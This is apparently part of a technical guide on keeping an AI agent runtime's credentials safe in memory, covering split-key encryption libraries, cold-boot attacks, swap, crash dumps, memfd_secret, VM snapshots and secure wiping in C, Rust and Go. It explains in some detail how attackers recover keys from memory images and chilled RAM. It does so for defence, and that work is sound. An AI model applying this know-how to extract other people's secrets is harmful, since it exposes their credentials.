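The threat model says decrypted secrets exist in plaintext "only briefly", but cached ones can last much longer because the pool has no timer to remove them. If the example runtime had 50 secrets of 32 bytes each, they would all fit in the cache. Each would stay readable from its first use until the program discarded it or exited, so the runtime would be little better off than one that decrypts everything at startup.

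The cache saves very little time. GoDaddy reports that reading a cached key in Asherah takes about 400 nanoseconds, while decrypting it from ordinary memory takes about one microsecond. At 600 calls an hour, the cache saves about a third of a millisecond per hour.

### Most tokens do not fit

Many of an agent's credentials are longer than 32 bytes. A classic GitHub personal access token has 40 characters, and the signed tokens that many login services issue often have hundreds.

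hardware-enclave stores anything over 32 bytes in a separate guarded buffer. Its tests check this for a request of 33 bytes, among others. It also caches only secrets that fill a slot exactly, so a 40-character token never enters the cache. The token therefore gets better protection than a 32-byte key would, with guard pages on both sides and no lasting plaintext copy. The price is a new set of pages for every use, which is the overhead that the pool was meant to avoid. For an agent runtime, the main benefit of the pool page is to hold the wrapping key.

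Operators can add pages with larger slots, up to a third of a page each. A second page with 256-byte slots would hold 14 tokens, because the code leaves the first two slots of every page unused even when they contain no key halves. Those tokens would be next to each other with no guard pages between them.

Enlarging the first page's slots instead is a bad idea. A comment in the code treats 32 bytes as the only possible size there, but the code rejects only smaller sizes. With 64-byte slots, the library would generate a 64-byte key and hide both halves with the same 32-byte hash. Anyone who read slot 0 could then XOR the two hidden halves to cancel out the hash, leaving the XOR of the two original halves.

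### Why a complete memory image reveals everything

Suppose an attacker obtains an exact copy of all the memory that a process is using. Encryption inside that memory does not protect the credentials, for the following reasons:

1. The image contains the ciphertext of every credential, because the program keeps all of them in memory.
2. It also contains *L* and *R*. The program must be able to decrypt a credential at any moment without outside help, so it must have both.
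3. The image shows the memory at a single instant, so *L* and *R* match. Re-keying every 8 milliseconds makes no difference.
4. The method for combining them is public. The attacker computes *L ⊕ H(R)* and has the wrapping key.
5. Each ciphertext is stored with everything else that decryption needs, so the attacker can decrypt all 50 credentials. The authentication tags confirm that the key is right.

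An attacker with a memory image can find *L* and *R* without much difficulty because hardware-enclave always puts them at the start of a page. A 4 GiB image has about a million pages, so the attacker can test the first 64 bytes of each page as a possible key. This takes about a million hashes and trial decryptions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

memguard's halves are in separate places, but its canary bytes make them easy to find. For a 32-byte secret, the two guard pages and the page between them all begin with the same 4,064 random bytes. An attacker can search the image for groups of three such pages, which will normally turn up only a few buffers, and then try them in pairs.

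The argument applies to any program that can decrypt its secrets using only what is in its own memory. A larger key or a better cipher does not help. The program has to keep something it needs for decryption outside its memory, for example in a security chip or another process.

Many of the memory images that attackers find are incomplete, though. hardware-enclave marks the pool page for exclusion from Linux core dumps. If Linux excludes it, a dump written between requests contains 50 ciphertexts and no key to decrypt them. (memguard disables core dumps by default.) Swapping may likewise write the ciphertext to disk while the locked key pages stay in memory. These cases are the best argument for encrypting secrets in memory. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine, however, is a complete image.

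### Partial and slow reads

Encryption also helps against an attacker who can read the process's memory. Suppose a flaw exposes a random 1% of the process's pages each time the attacker exploits it, and the 50 credentials are on 50 different pages.

- If the credentials are in plaintext, a single read has about a 39% chance of catching at least one of them.
- With hardware-enclave, the attacker needs the pool page and at least one ciphertext. The chance is about 0.4%.
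- With memguard, the attacker needs the pages with both halves and at least one ciphertext. The chance is about 0.004%.

After 100 reads, the attacker has a 63% chance of having seen hardware-enclave's pool page. The key halves on that page never change, so they can decrypt ciphertexts captured in any other read. With memguard, a single read would have to capture both halves, and the chance of that happening in 100 reads is about 1%. The leftover hashes in memguard's later code make the true figure somewhat higher.

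These estimates exclude credentials in use at the time and the copies in header strings and request buffers, which are outside the protected buffers. An attacker who finds a token there doesn't need the wrapping key. Code running inside the process can get that key anyway, because hardware-enclave has a public function that returns it whole.

### Cold-boot attacks

Some attackers can copy all of a computer's memory, but with errors. The best-known method is a cold-boot attack. Memguard's encryption scheme defends against this attack, according to its documentation.

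A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to renew it many times a second. When the power goes off, the bits fade, but not immediately. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen et al., 2008) measured how long this takes on six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal temperatures, the bits took from about 2.5 seconds to about 35 seconds to fade completely, depending on the computer.

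Cooling greatly slows the fading. The researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster. After ten minutes without power, typically fewer than 1% of the bits were wrong. In liquid nitrogen, one memory module had lost only 0.17% of its bits after an hour.

An attacker can use this in three ways. The simplest is to restart the computer with a small program that copies whatever is left in memory. The attacker can also cut the power briefly before restarting, so the operating system can't erase anything first. The third way is to move the chilled chips to another computer, which avoids any erasing the original computer does at startup. Halderman and colleagues recovered the keys of several disk encryption products. They also extracted private keys from Apache web servers, which, like an agent runtime, hold long-lived secrets in memory.

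Bit errors alone do not protect an ordinary encryption key. Programs that use the AES cipher usually expand the key into a longer series of values and keep them all in memory. These values depend on one another, so an attacker can use them to correct the errors. With 10% of the bits decayed, the researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within a few seconds.

A split key makes this harder. The expanded key is not supposed to be in memory between uses, and *R* is random, so it has no pattern that would help correct it. The hash also magnifies errors, because one wrong bit in *R* changes about half the bits of *H(R)* and makes the resulting key useless. If the program simply stored *K ⊕ R*, the same error would change only one bit of the key.

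Re-keying doesn't help here, because cutting the power stops the program and leaves a matching pair in memory. It does help against burn-in, a slight physical change in a memory cell that holds the same value for a long time. Halderman and colleagues mention security researcher Peter Gutmann's advice not to keep a key in one place for more than several minutes. memguard follows that advice, but hardware-enclave does not.

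### OpenSSH's larger pre-key

OpenSSH, the standard program for secure remote logins, uses a different defence for the private keys it has to keep in memory. According to *encrypting secrets in memory*, it stores a 16 KiB block of random data, called a pre-key, and hashes the whole block whenever it needs the encryption key. One wrong bit in the block gives the wrong key. The pre-key never changes, but it has 131,072 bits, 256 times as many as *L* and *R* together.

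The table shows how the two methods would perform at different error rates. Halderman and colleagues measured all the rates except 1%, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent.

| Share of bits that are wrong | Split key: average wrong bits | Split key: chance of a perfect copy | Pre-key: average wrong bits | Pre-key: chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000095% (1999 desktop, 5 minutes, cooled) | 0.0005 | 99.95% | 0.1 | 88% |
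| 0.025% (2006 laptop, 40 seconds, cooled) | 0.1 | 88% | 33 | Almost zero |
| 0.18% (2006 laptop, 80 seconds, cooled) | 0.9 | 40% | 236 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 5 | 0.6% | 1,311 | Almost zero |
| 41% (1999 desktop, 60 seconds, not cooled) | 210 | Almost zero | 53,740 | Almost zero |

memguard's claim to defend against cold-boot attacks therefore holds mainly when the attacker does not cool the chips. With cooling, the attacker often gets a perfect copy of both halves. Even at an error rate of 1%, a patient attacker could succeed by guessing. There are about 290 billion ways to choose five wrong bits out of 512, and a modern computer can test that many. Halderman and colleagues also found that most cells decay in a predictable direction, which narrows the search further.

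The pre-key does much better at most of these error rates, though it uses four pages of memory and requires a longer hash for each use. But even the pre-key adds no protection against an exact image, such as a virtual machine snapshot.

memguard's developer considered the pre-key and decided against it, noting that both methods have the same weak point when the program reassembles the key. SecMem's *Crate sec_mem*, the documentation of a Rust library for Linux, offers an OpenSSH-style pre-key as an option that is off by default. The library also keeps its master key in a type of memory that Linux hides even from most of its own kernel code.

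In an agent runtime, the reassembled wrapping key is exposed for less time than the decrypted tokens. If the runtime makes 600 calls an hour and the key is whole for one microsecond per call, the key is exposed for a total of 0.6 milliseconds each hour. Tokens that stay in their request headers for half a second per call are exposed for 300 seconds.

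## Keeping memory out of swap, crash dumps and machine snapshots

memguard and hardware-enclave lock the pages that hold plaintext and key halves, so the operating system won't write them to swap. But memory also reaches the disk when a process crashes, when a laptop hibernates, and when someone saves a virtual machine. Different settings control each of these, and a page lock affects only the first route. A file on disk can outlive the process by months and end up in backups, where a scavenger may find it.

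### Locking pages against swap

On Linux, a program can use the mlock system call to lock pages in physical memory until it unlocks them or exits. The manual page *mlock(2)* explains that programs do this with passwords and keys because a swapped copy could remain on disk long after the program has erased the original.

The kernel locks whole pages, so locking a 40-character GitHub token locks 4,096 bytes, or 8,192 if the token crosses a page boundary. Locks also do not stack, so if two tokens share a page and the program locks both, unlocking the first also unlocks the second. The program can avoid this by giving each buffer its own page, or by locking a shared page once and leaving it locked.

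Child processes are a less obvious problem, and an agent runtime starts many of them because its tools are often separate programs. A Linux process usually starts a program by copying itself (a fork) and then loading the new program in the copy (an exec). After the fork, parent and child share each physical page until one of them writes to it, but the child does not inherit the parent's memory locks. If the parent wipes a token just after forking, the kernel gives the parent a separate copy of the page to overwrite, and the child keeps the original, unlocked and with the token still on it. An exec normally discards that page within milliseconds, but a worker process forked without an exec can keep it for hours.

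*madvise(2)* describes two ways to keep a forked child process from inheriting the contents of marked pages on Linux. MADV_DONTFORK withholds the pages from the child, and MADV_WIPEONFORK gives it zero-filled pages instead.

### How much a process may lock

An unprivileged Linux process can lock memory only up to a limit called RLIMIT_MEMLOCK. For many years the default was 64 KiB, or 16 pages of 4 KiB. memguard's split key uses three locked pages, so that default left 13, too few to hold the example runtime's 50 credentials in plaintext buffers.

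The kernel's developers had chosen the default limit of 64 KiB on locked memory in 2008, at the request of the GnuPG encryption project. *Increase default MLOCK_LIMIT to 8 MiB* (DeVault, 2021) raised it mainly for fast disk and network operations, which also need locked memory. The kernel developer Andrew Morton objected that only a system's operator can know the right value (Corbet, 2021, *In search of an appropriate RLIMIT_MEMLOCK default*), but the change went into Linux 5.16.

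PostgreSQL's *io_uring ENOMEM on Linux 6.14+* (2026) includes limits measured on several systems. The table converts them into pages and adds the Windows default.

| System | Limit | Pages of 4 KiB |
|---|---|---|
| Linux before 5.16, kernel default | 64 KiB | 16 |
| Windows, default minimum working set | 200 KiB | 50, minus a small overhead |
| Debian and Fedora 41, measured | 8,192 KiB | 2,048 |
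| Ubuntu 24.04, measured | 2,044,616 KiB | 511,154 |

With 2,048 pages, the shortage that led memguard to add encryption has largely gone. But a service, a container and a login shell on the same machine can each inherit a different limit, so the runtime should read its own limit at startup. It can raise its soft limit (the one the kernel enforces) up to its hard limit without special rights. The documentation for the Go library secmem (2026), not to be confused with the Rust library SecMem, still gives the outdated Linux default of 64 KiB.

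When a process reaches its locked-memory limit, mlock returns an error and locks nothing. A program that ignores the error leaves its secrets in ordinary, swappable memory. When Open Sesame has to rely on mlock, it logs a warning and continues, whereas secmem refuses to create the buffer. Refusing is safer for the secret but can stop the agent mid-task. Raising the limit before the first allocation usually prevents the error.

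The Windows equivalent of mlock is VirtualLock. Its limit depends on the process's minimum working set, the amount of memory that Windows tries to keep resident for the process. According to Microsoft's *SetProcessWorkingSetSize function (memoryapi.h)*, the default is 50 pages, so 50 credentials on separate pages would narrowly exceed the limit, though the program can request more. The program has to lock a page before making it inaccessible, because VirtualLock rejects inaccessible pages.

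VirtualLock keeps memory out of the page file, the Windows form of swap. Windows never paged out locked memory in practice, and Microsoft has since guaranteed that behavior. Some older advice says otherwise, based on a 2007 Microsoft post, *VirtualLock only locks your memory into the working set*, which argued that Windows could write out locked pages whenever all of a program's threads were waiting. A follow-up note withdrew the claim, and Microsoft's *VirtualLock locks your memory into the working set* (2014) corrected it in full.

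### Swap beyond the locked buffers

Locked buffers do not protect header strings and request buffers on the ordinary heap. A Linux program can lock all its present and future memory with mlockall, but a runtime that uses 300 MiB would far exceed an 8 MiB limit on locked memory. If the program has asked to lock future memory, later allocations can fail once it reaches the limit, and the kernel may kill the process when its stack needs to grow.

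Encrypting the swap space is more practical. Linux can encrypt a swap partition with a random key that it generates at each boot and never stores, so the old contents become unreadable when the machine shuts down. macOS encrypts swap by default. On Windows, BitLocker encrypts the page file if it is turned on for the drive that holds the file. Encryption protects swap from someone who takes the disk or finds an old copy of it, but an administrator on the running machine can still read swap in decrypted form.

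Many systems compress idle memory before resorting to the disk. Linux's zram creates a swap device inside physical memory, and Fedora uses it by default. Linux's zswap also compresses pages in memory but can later move them to a swap device on disk. The compressed pages are not encrypted, so anyone who obtains a memory image can decompress them, although a plain text search of the image may miss a token inside them.

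### Hibernation ignores page locks

A hibernating computer writes its memory to disk before powering off. This includes locked pages, because programs could not resume without them. *mlock(2)* warns about this, and Microsoft's 2007 post makes the same point about the Windows hibernation file.

Servers rarely hibernate, but many people run agents on laptops. If a laptop hibernates with OpenClaw running, the hibernation image contains every credential in OpenClaw's startup snapshot. A runtime that keeps its credentials encrypted is just as exposed, because the image also contains the matching halves of the wrapping key.

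Full-disk encryption protects the hibernation image if it covers where the system stores the image. Swap encrypted with a new random key at each boot doesn't work with hibernation, since the computer needs the old key to read the image when it wakes. The operator has to either use a persistent key, which the user unlocks at startup, or turn hibernation off.

### Leaving buffers out of a crash dump

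A Linux core dump includes the heap by default, but since Linux 3.4 a program can exclude pages by marking them with MADV_DONTDUMP. The mark overrides the system's general filter for what goes into a dump. *coredump*, the Linux kernel change that introduced it, was mainly for QEMU, a virtual machine program whose crash dumps would otherwise include all of a guest's memory, but it also mentioned security-sensitive programs.

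When pages are excluded with MADV_DONTDUMP, developers can still use the rest of the dump for debugging. The rest includes the header string of any request in progress and any old header strings still on the heap, so MADV_DONTDUMP protects a wrapping key well but protects tokens in use poorly.

### Turning dumps off for the whole process

A process can also set RLIMIT_CORE, the maximum size of its core dump, to zero, which prevents the kernel from writing a dump file directly. However, the kernel ignores the limit when the system passes dumps to a handler program, as the Linux man-pages explain. The handler runs as root and can store whatever it receives.

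Most Linux distributions use systemd to start and supervise other programs, and many also use its core dump handler. The kernel's default for RLIMIT_CORE is zero, but systemd raises it to infinity early in boot for every program it starts, so a machine with systemd's handler installed collects core dumps by default. That handler applies a limit of zero if one is set. Other handlers have to get the limit from the kernel and apply it themselves, and an operator cannot assume that they do.

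PR_SET_DUMPABLE is more reliable because it takes effect before any handler runs. A process that sets this attribute to zero produces no core dump, and debuggers can't attach to it without special privileges. This closes one of the ways a code runner under the same user could read the process's memory. According to *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)*, the kernel resets the attribute to a system-wide value when the process changes its effective user. That value is zero by default, but an administrator may have changed it, so a service that starts as root and then switches to an ordinary account should set the attribute after the switch.

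A runtime needs both settings, which also behave differently in child processes. A program started with exec inherits RLIMIT_CORE but normally becomes dumpable again. If the runtime passes a token to a tool server in an environment variable, setting PR_SET_DUMPABLE in the runtime does not protect the tool server's copy.

systemd's handler usually keeps dumps in /var/lib/systemd/coredump and deletes them after a few days. It also writes an entry in the system log, and *systemd-coredump(8)* lists the crashed program's command line and all its environment variables among the fields in that entry. The system deletes log entries and dump files on separate schedules, so an API key from an environment variable can remain in the log after the dump has gone. Setting *Storage=none* and *ProcessSizeMax=0* stops the handler from keeping the memory image, but not from writing the log entry.

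### Crash reporters inside the program

Some programs contain their own crash reporter, which collects memory from the failing process and sends it to the developer. These reporters do not use the kernel's core dumps, so RLIMIT_CORE has no effect on them. Google's Breakpad turns the dumpable attribute back on before it writes a report. Its standard reports contain mainly the stack, where whole tokens are less common than on the heap, but developers can configure it to include more memory.

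OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a JavaScript system that can write a diagnostic report after a fatal error. That report lists environment variables unless the operator excludes them. On Windows, secmem flags each protected buffer for exclusion from the system's own error-reporting service. On macOS, secmem cannot exclude individual buffers and can only set the process-wide limit to zero.

When the whole operating system crashes, Linux's kdump can save all physical memory, and Windows can write a complete memory dump. Settings inside one process do not prevent either, but an administrator can configure both to omit the memory of ordinary programs.

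### The gap before hardening code runs

A program can protect itself only after it has started. By then its environment variables are already in memory, and the language runtime may load libraries and configuration files before the programmer's own code begins. The hardware-enclave threat model lists a core dump during this period as a remaining risk. The library's hardening function, which sets RLIMIT_CORE and PR_SET_DUMPABLE, runs automatically when the library creates the buffer pool. If a runtime reads its credentials before creating the pool, a core dump in between could expose them.

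The operator can close much of this gap from outside the process. A systemd service file can contain *LimitCORE=0*, and container engines have an equivalent option, so the limit applies from the first instruction. Lowering the hard limit as well stops a compromised process from raising it again without special rights. The remaining weakness is a dump handler that ignores the limit.

### What memfd_secret hides from the kernel

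The Linux kernel normally keeps a map of nearly all physical memory, which lets it read any page in the map directly. Many features that expose one process's memory to another rely on this access. The memfd_secret system call creates a secret memory area and removes its pages from the map, so only processes with access to that area can address them.

The runtime creates the area, sets its size and maps it into its own address space. Linux then treats the pages as locked, so they never reach swap, and leaves them out of core dumps. Another process can't read them through the kernel's files for inspecting memory, even if it runs as root.

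The kernel cannot read the pages on the program's behalf either, so a program cannot pass a pointer to this memory in a system call. To write a token to a file or a pipe, it must first copy the token to ordinary memory. An HTTPS request doesn't need such a copy, because the TLS library encrypts the header before the kernel handles it, but common HTTP libraries make one anyway. The best use of memfd_secret in an agent runtime is therefore to hold the wrapping key, which never leaves the process. SecMem does this, with a documented read time of about 3.2 microseconds.

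According to *memfd_secret(2)*, there is "no 100% guarantee" that the kernel can't reach the pages, although Open Sesame's documentation describes them as beyond the reach of any kernel code. An attacker who controls the kernel can rebuild the missing map entries, and a sufficiently privileged debugger can take control of the process and make it copy the secret elsewhere. Both take much more work than reading a file, so memfd_secret is still a real improvement over mlock against an attacker who can read other processes' memory but doesn't control the kernel.

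Linux also refuses to hibernate while any memfd_secret area exists, so an agent that runs all day can stop its user's laptop from hibernating. In a discussion under LWN's *memfd_secret() in 5.14* (2021), the kernel developer David Hildenbrand explained that hibernation would have to put the pages back in the kernel's map, and that even a brief exposure there was considered a risk. For the same reason, the kernel cannot move these pages in physical memory. They also count toward RLIMIT_MEMLOCK. The feature arrived in Linux 5.14 and has been on by default since version 6.5, but only if the distribution built its kernel with support. Open Sesame tests for the feature at startup, before turning on a sandbox that would block the test. If the feature is missing, Open Sesame falls back to mlock and MADV_DONTDUMP.

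### Containers share the host's disk and kernel

Containers on one machine share a kernel, so the setting that chooses a dump handler applies to the whole machine. The handler normally runs outside the container. Arch Linux's *COREDUMP.CONF(5)* notes that a dump from a process in a container is saved on the host. Deleting the container does not delete that file. Newer versions of systemd can pass a dump back to the container for processing.

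Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, by default does not start on a machine that has swap enabled. Its support for swap became stable in version 1.34, in 2025. Even when the machine has swap enabled, containers can't use it unless the operator selects LimitedSwap mode. In that mode, a container still gets no swap if its memory request equals its memory limit, so an operator can keep an agent runtime's memory out of swap by setting the two to the same value.

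Kubernetes can provide credentials to a container as files on tmpfs, an in-memory filesystem. Linux can swap tmpfs pages to disk. Linux 6.3 added an option to prevent this, and Kubernetes uses it where the kernel supports it. On an older kernel with swap enabled, the credential files can still reach the disk.

Kubernetes can have a container engine save a checkpoint of a running container, usually with a tool called CRIU, so that someone can restore or examine the container later. The checkpoint archive on the machine's disk contains all the memory pages of the container's processes, which the Kubernetes documentation warns may include encryption keys. CRIU runs with administrator rights here, so PR_SET_DUMPABLE does not stop it.

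### A sandbox snapshot saves all guest memory

Many services run agents in microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly. Firecracker, which AWS developed, can pause a microVM and save its memory to one file and the state of its virtual hardware to another. The service E2B uses Firecracker for agent sandboxes. When a customer pauses a sandbox, E2B saves its files and memory, including running processes and loaded variables, so the agent can later continue where it stopped.

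The agent runtime's use of mlock, MADV_DONTDUMP or memfd_secret doesn't affect this file. These instruct the guest's kernel, but the host treats the guest's entire memory as one block of data. The host may even swap out a page that the guest has locked. Splitting the wrapping key doesn't help either.

If a service pauses a sandbox 20 times a day and keeps each memory snapshot for 30 days, it will have 600 snapshots. If the runtime held the same token throughout that period and nobody has rotated it, a copy taken from any snapshot will still work. Wiping the token from the live sandbox's memory doesn't remove it from the saved snapshots.

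Operators also use a single snapshot as a template for many sandboxes, because restoring one is faster than booting. If the runtime had already loaded its credentials, every copy starts with the same tokens and wrapping key. The operator should take the template snapshot before the runtime receives its first credential. Before later pauses, the runtime can finish its requests and discard its credentials, then fetch them again when it resumes, although stray copies on the heap may still be in the snapshot. Holding the real credential in a broker outside the sandbox keeps it out of the snapshot.

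### The signing key in the Storm-0558 attack

In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organizations, including US government agencies. This is the best-known case of a secret reportedly exposed in a crash dump, but the crash dump's role is less certain than many retellings suggest.

*Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published in September 2023, describes what Microsoft considered the most probable way that attackers obtained a key for signing consumer logins. A system that used the key crashed in April 2021. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the crash dump, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, left it there. Staff later moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate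 network, and Microsoft's scans for credentials missed the key. The attackers then compromised the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft.

On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure signing environment, and that the attackers had accessed it in a debugging environment through the compromised account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the attack, criticized the delay because Microsoft had told the board in November 2023 that its published explanation was inaccurate.

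The case therefore does not prove that a crash dump leaked the key. The faults Microsoft described are still worth checking for in an agent's crash reporting, particularly a filter that can miss a secret and a process that moves dumps to a less secure network.

### Checklist

On Linux:

1. Set *LimitCORE=0* and a sufficient *LimitMEMLOCK* in the service file, or the equivalent container options.
2. Set PR_SET_DUMPABLE to zero at the start of the program, after any change of user and before loading credentials.
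3. Put the wrapping key in memfd_secret memory if the kernel supports it and the machine does not need to hibernate. Otherwise use mlock, MADV_DONTDUMP and MADV_DONTFORK, and check that each call succeeded.
4. Find out which program handles core dumps on the host, and turn off storage if nobody needs them. Check any crash reporter inside the runtime separately.
5. Turn swap off or encrypt it, and turn hibernation off unless the disk that holds the image is encrypted.
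6. Take template snapshots before loading credentials. Restrict access to later snapshots and checkpoints, encrypt them, and delete them on a schedule.
7. Read the VmLck line in the process's status file under /proc, which shows how much memory it has actually locked.

On macOS:

1. Turn on FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, to protect the hibernation image.
2. Set both the soft and hard core dump limits to zero before loading credentials.
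3. Lock secret buffers with mlock, and check the result.
4. Find out what any crash reporter in the program collects.

On Windows:

1. Turn on BitLocker for every drive that holds a page file or hibernation file. Turn hibernation off if the machine does not need it.
2. Raise the minimum working set, then lock secret buffers with VirtualLock.
3. Exclude those buffers from Windows Error Reporting.
4. Configure system crash dumps so that they omit the memory of ordinary programs.

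## Erasing the copies that languages and libraries make

Page locks and dump settings do not cover the header strings and request buffers on the ordinary heap. The main defence for these is to wipe them. In C this takes one line of code, but the compiler may delete that line, and even if it runs, it erases only one copy.

### How one token becomes several

Strings can leave copies behind when they grow. Suppose a runtime reads a 900-character login token from the network in pieces of 100 characters, into a buffer that starts at 128 bytes and doubles whenever the next piece does not fit. If the memory manager can't extend the buffer in place, it allocates a larger one, copies the contents and frees the old one. By the end, the token is in a 1,024-byte buffer, and three freed buffers hold its first 100, 200 and 500 characters. Wiping the final buffer does not erase these partial copies. A program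 can avoid the problem by reserving enough space at the start.

Function calls leave smaller traces of a token. The processor works on values in registers, a few dozen small storage cells, and copying a token moves it through them in chunks of perhaps 16 or 32 bytes. When a function needs more registers than the processor has, the compiled code saves the contents of some to the stack, which can include pieces of the token. No variable in the source code refers to these copies, so no line of it wipes them.

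Libraries add whole copies of a secret. A JSON parser usually creates a new string for each value, so a program that wipes the parsed token still holds the response text that contained it. Encryption libraries also copy keys. In *runtime/secret*, a discussion among Go developers, one participant pointed out that creating an AES cipher allocates memory for the expanded key. The caller can wipe its own key but has no normal way to reach the expanded one. The developers of a Go version of the WireGuard network protocol had resorted to a language feature for inspecting other code's private data to find and clear the key.

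### Following a password through a simulated computer

*Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2004) measured how far such copies spread. The researchers ran complete operating systems inside a simulated PC called TaintBochs, which kept a flag for every byte of memory. When a password was typed or arrived from the network, TaintBochs flagged its bytes. When the simulated processor copied a flagged byte or calculated something from it, TaintBochs flagged the result too. The researchers could therefore follow a password through encoding changes that would have hidden it from a text search. The method could still miss copies made through a series of if-statements, so it could find leaks but not prove that there were none.

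In one experiment, a user submitted a password through a web form to the Apache web server, which passed it to a short Perl script. The script loaded Perl's standard module for handling forms and never looked at the password. After the request had finished, the full password was still in eight places:

- a network packet buffer in the Linux kernel
- two Apache input buffers, one on the heap and one on the stack
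- an Apache output buffer
- the kernel's buffer for the pipe between Apache and Perl
- Perl's 4 KB input buffer
- two Perl strings

An agent runtime that gets a token from a helper program through a pipe uses a similar chain of buffers.

The programs in the study are long out of date, so the count of eight does not describe current software, but the fixes are still instructive. Chow and colleagues changed the string type in the Mozilla browser so that it cleared its contents whenever the program discarded a string. This halved the amount of password data in Mozilla's strings, with no noticeable loss of speed. The remaining data came from code that explicitly copied text out of that type. In the text editor Emacs, two added lines cleared old keyboard events and discarded strings. In both programs, clearing memory inside the shared code worked better than relying on every caller to do it. However,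 developers of agent runtimes can rarely change the string type of Python or JavaScript.

### Compilers that delete the wipe

A typical C program clears a password with the standard function memset and then frees the memory. Because nothing reads the zeros before the memory is freed, the compiler removes the memset call. This optimization, called dead store elimination, is legal because the contents of unreachable memory are not part of a program's behavior under the C standard.

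Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, checked how well programmers had dealt with this. They built 11 open-source security projects, as they stood in October 2016, with a modified Clang compiler that reported each write it removed. They inspected the reports by hand to find deleted wipes, and separately judged whether each project's wiping function was reliable.

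| Result | Projects | Wipes removed | Of these, wipes of sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable wiping function | NSS, OpenVPN, Kerberos, Libsodium | 33 | 19 |
| Reliable function, not always used | Tarsnap, Libgcrypt, Crypto++, Tor | 18 | 13 |
| Reliable and used consistently | Bitcoin, OpenSSH, OpenSSL | 0 | 0 |

Libsodium is in the first group because one of its fallback methods fails under link-time optimization, where the compiler examines the whole program at once. Its default build did not use that setting, and the compiler removed none of its wipes. Kerberos used a trick that worked with the GCC compiler but could fail with Clang. Most developers who received a report that the compiler had removed sensitive wipes fixed the problem.

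A deleted wipe does no damage until something else exposes the memory. OpenSSH patched a flaw of this kind in January 2016, shortly before the study. A malicious server could read users' private keys because a memory leak exposed data that wipes had failed to erase.

Ordinary tests do not catch a missing wipe, because the program produces the same output with or without it. Yang and colleagues concluded that reading the compiled machine code was the only reliable check. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether removing dead writes has introduced a new leak, so no general tool can fully replace that inspection.

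The practical remedy is a clearing function that the platform guarantees the compiler won't remove, such as SecureZeroMemory on Windows or explicit_bzero on the BSD systems and Linux. The C23 standard added memset_explicit for the same purpose. These functions clear the buffer they receive but not registers or stale stack space. After hashing a password, the C library musl clears those by running the same hashing function again on a harmless test password, which overwrites the same registers and stack positions. The second run also checks that the function works correctly.

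### Rust: reliable wipes, and copies that escape them

Rust has no garbage collector. It drops a value, meaning it runs the value's cleanup code, at a predictable point, usually when the value goes out of scope. The zeroize library wipes memory with writes that the compiler may not remove, and the secrecy library wraps a credential in a type that uses zeroize on drop and hides the value from debug output. ANSSI's *Memory management*, part of the French cybersecurity agency's guide to Rust, recommends zeroize or an equivalent low-level write for sensitive data. It also warns that a program can fail to drop a value, in which case the wipe never runs. A process that aborts also skips its drops.

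According to *Crate secrecy*, the library's documentation, secrecy does not lock pages in memory, so the runtime must keep them out of swap another way. When secrecy loads a credential from a format such as JSON, the program must clean up the unparsed input itself.

Moves also leave copies behind, though less obviously. Returning a value from a function or handing it to another owner moves it. *Move Semantics Rust vs C++*, a forum discussion, explains that a move copies the bytes and neither clears the old ones nor runs cleanup code on them. To demonstrate this, a small test program can create a four-byte key, return it from a function, use it and drop it. In one run, the key had a different address when it was created, used and wiped. After the wipe, it was still readable at the address where it had been used.

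Keeping the token on the heap avoids most of this copying, because a move then copies only a pointer to the token. However, the token must not outgrow its block. When zeroize clears a string, it overwrites the entire current block, including unused space, but it cannot clear earlier blocks because it has no record of them. A runtime that joins "Bearer " to a 40-character token should therefore reserve 47 bytes before writing anything.

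*Memory zeroization*, draft guidance from the security company Trail of Bits, describes three levels of protection. The easiest is a set of simple coding rules that make sure the program clears each value before dropping it. This does not guarantee erasure, because the compiler can put further copies on the stack. The common Rust HTTP libraries also store header values in ordinary buffers and free those buffers without wiping them.

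### Go: running code in secret mode

Secrets are harder to wipe from memory in Go than in Rust, partly because Go has a garbage collector. Go also copies the stack to a larger block when a function needs more stack space, normally without clearing the old block. Go's developers deprecated a method for resetting a cipher because its documentation promised to remove the key from memory, and they said nothing in Go could guarantee that.

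Since February 2026, Go has included an experimental package, runtime/secret, that clears such leftovers from inside the language's own runtime system. A programmer passes a function to secret.Do, which handles it in five steps, as the source code from Go (2024) shows:

1. Go adds one to a counter, which turns on secret mode. Using a counter lets one call to Do contain another.
2. It runs the function inside a helper that catches any panic, Go's term for a serious runtime error.
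3. It overwrites the registers and the stack space that the function used.
4. It subtracts one from the counter.
5. If the function panicked, Go raises the error again as if it had started in Do, so the error trace reveals nothing about the secret function.

According to Morsing's *runtime/secret*, the note accompanying the code, Go clears the old stack if the stack has to grow while secret mode is on. Go also marks every heap object created in that mode and overwrites it with zeros when the collector frees it.

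Do clears the registers and stack before it returns, but a header string on the heap stays readable until the program has dropped every reference to it and the garbage collector has identified it as unreachable. Go forces a collection if none has run for two minutes. The example runtime makes a call every six seconds, so strings from up to 20 calls could accumulate between collections. The program can force a collection after each request, which takes some processor time.

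The package documentation for Go's *secret* (2026) lists further limits. `Do` does not protect global variables that the function writes to, and an object attached to a panic stays in memory while anything refers to it. The package supports only Linux, on 64-bit x86 and Arm processors. On other platforms, `Do` runs the function with no protection and no warning, so an agent that wipes its memory on a server may leave secrets in memory on a developer's Mac. The program can check whether protection is active by calling `Enabled` inside the protected code.

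The package was still experimental in August 2026, and it exists only in programs built with a special setting. Go (2026) lists one change to it in version 1.27, released that month. Goroutines, Go's lightweight threads, now run in secret mode if code in secret mode starts them.

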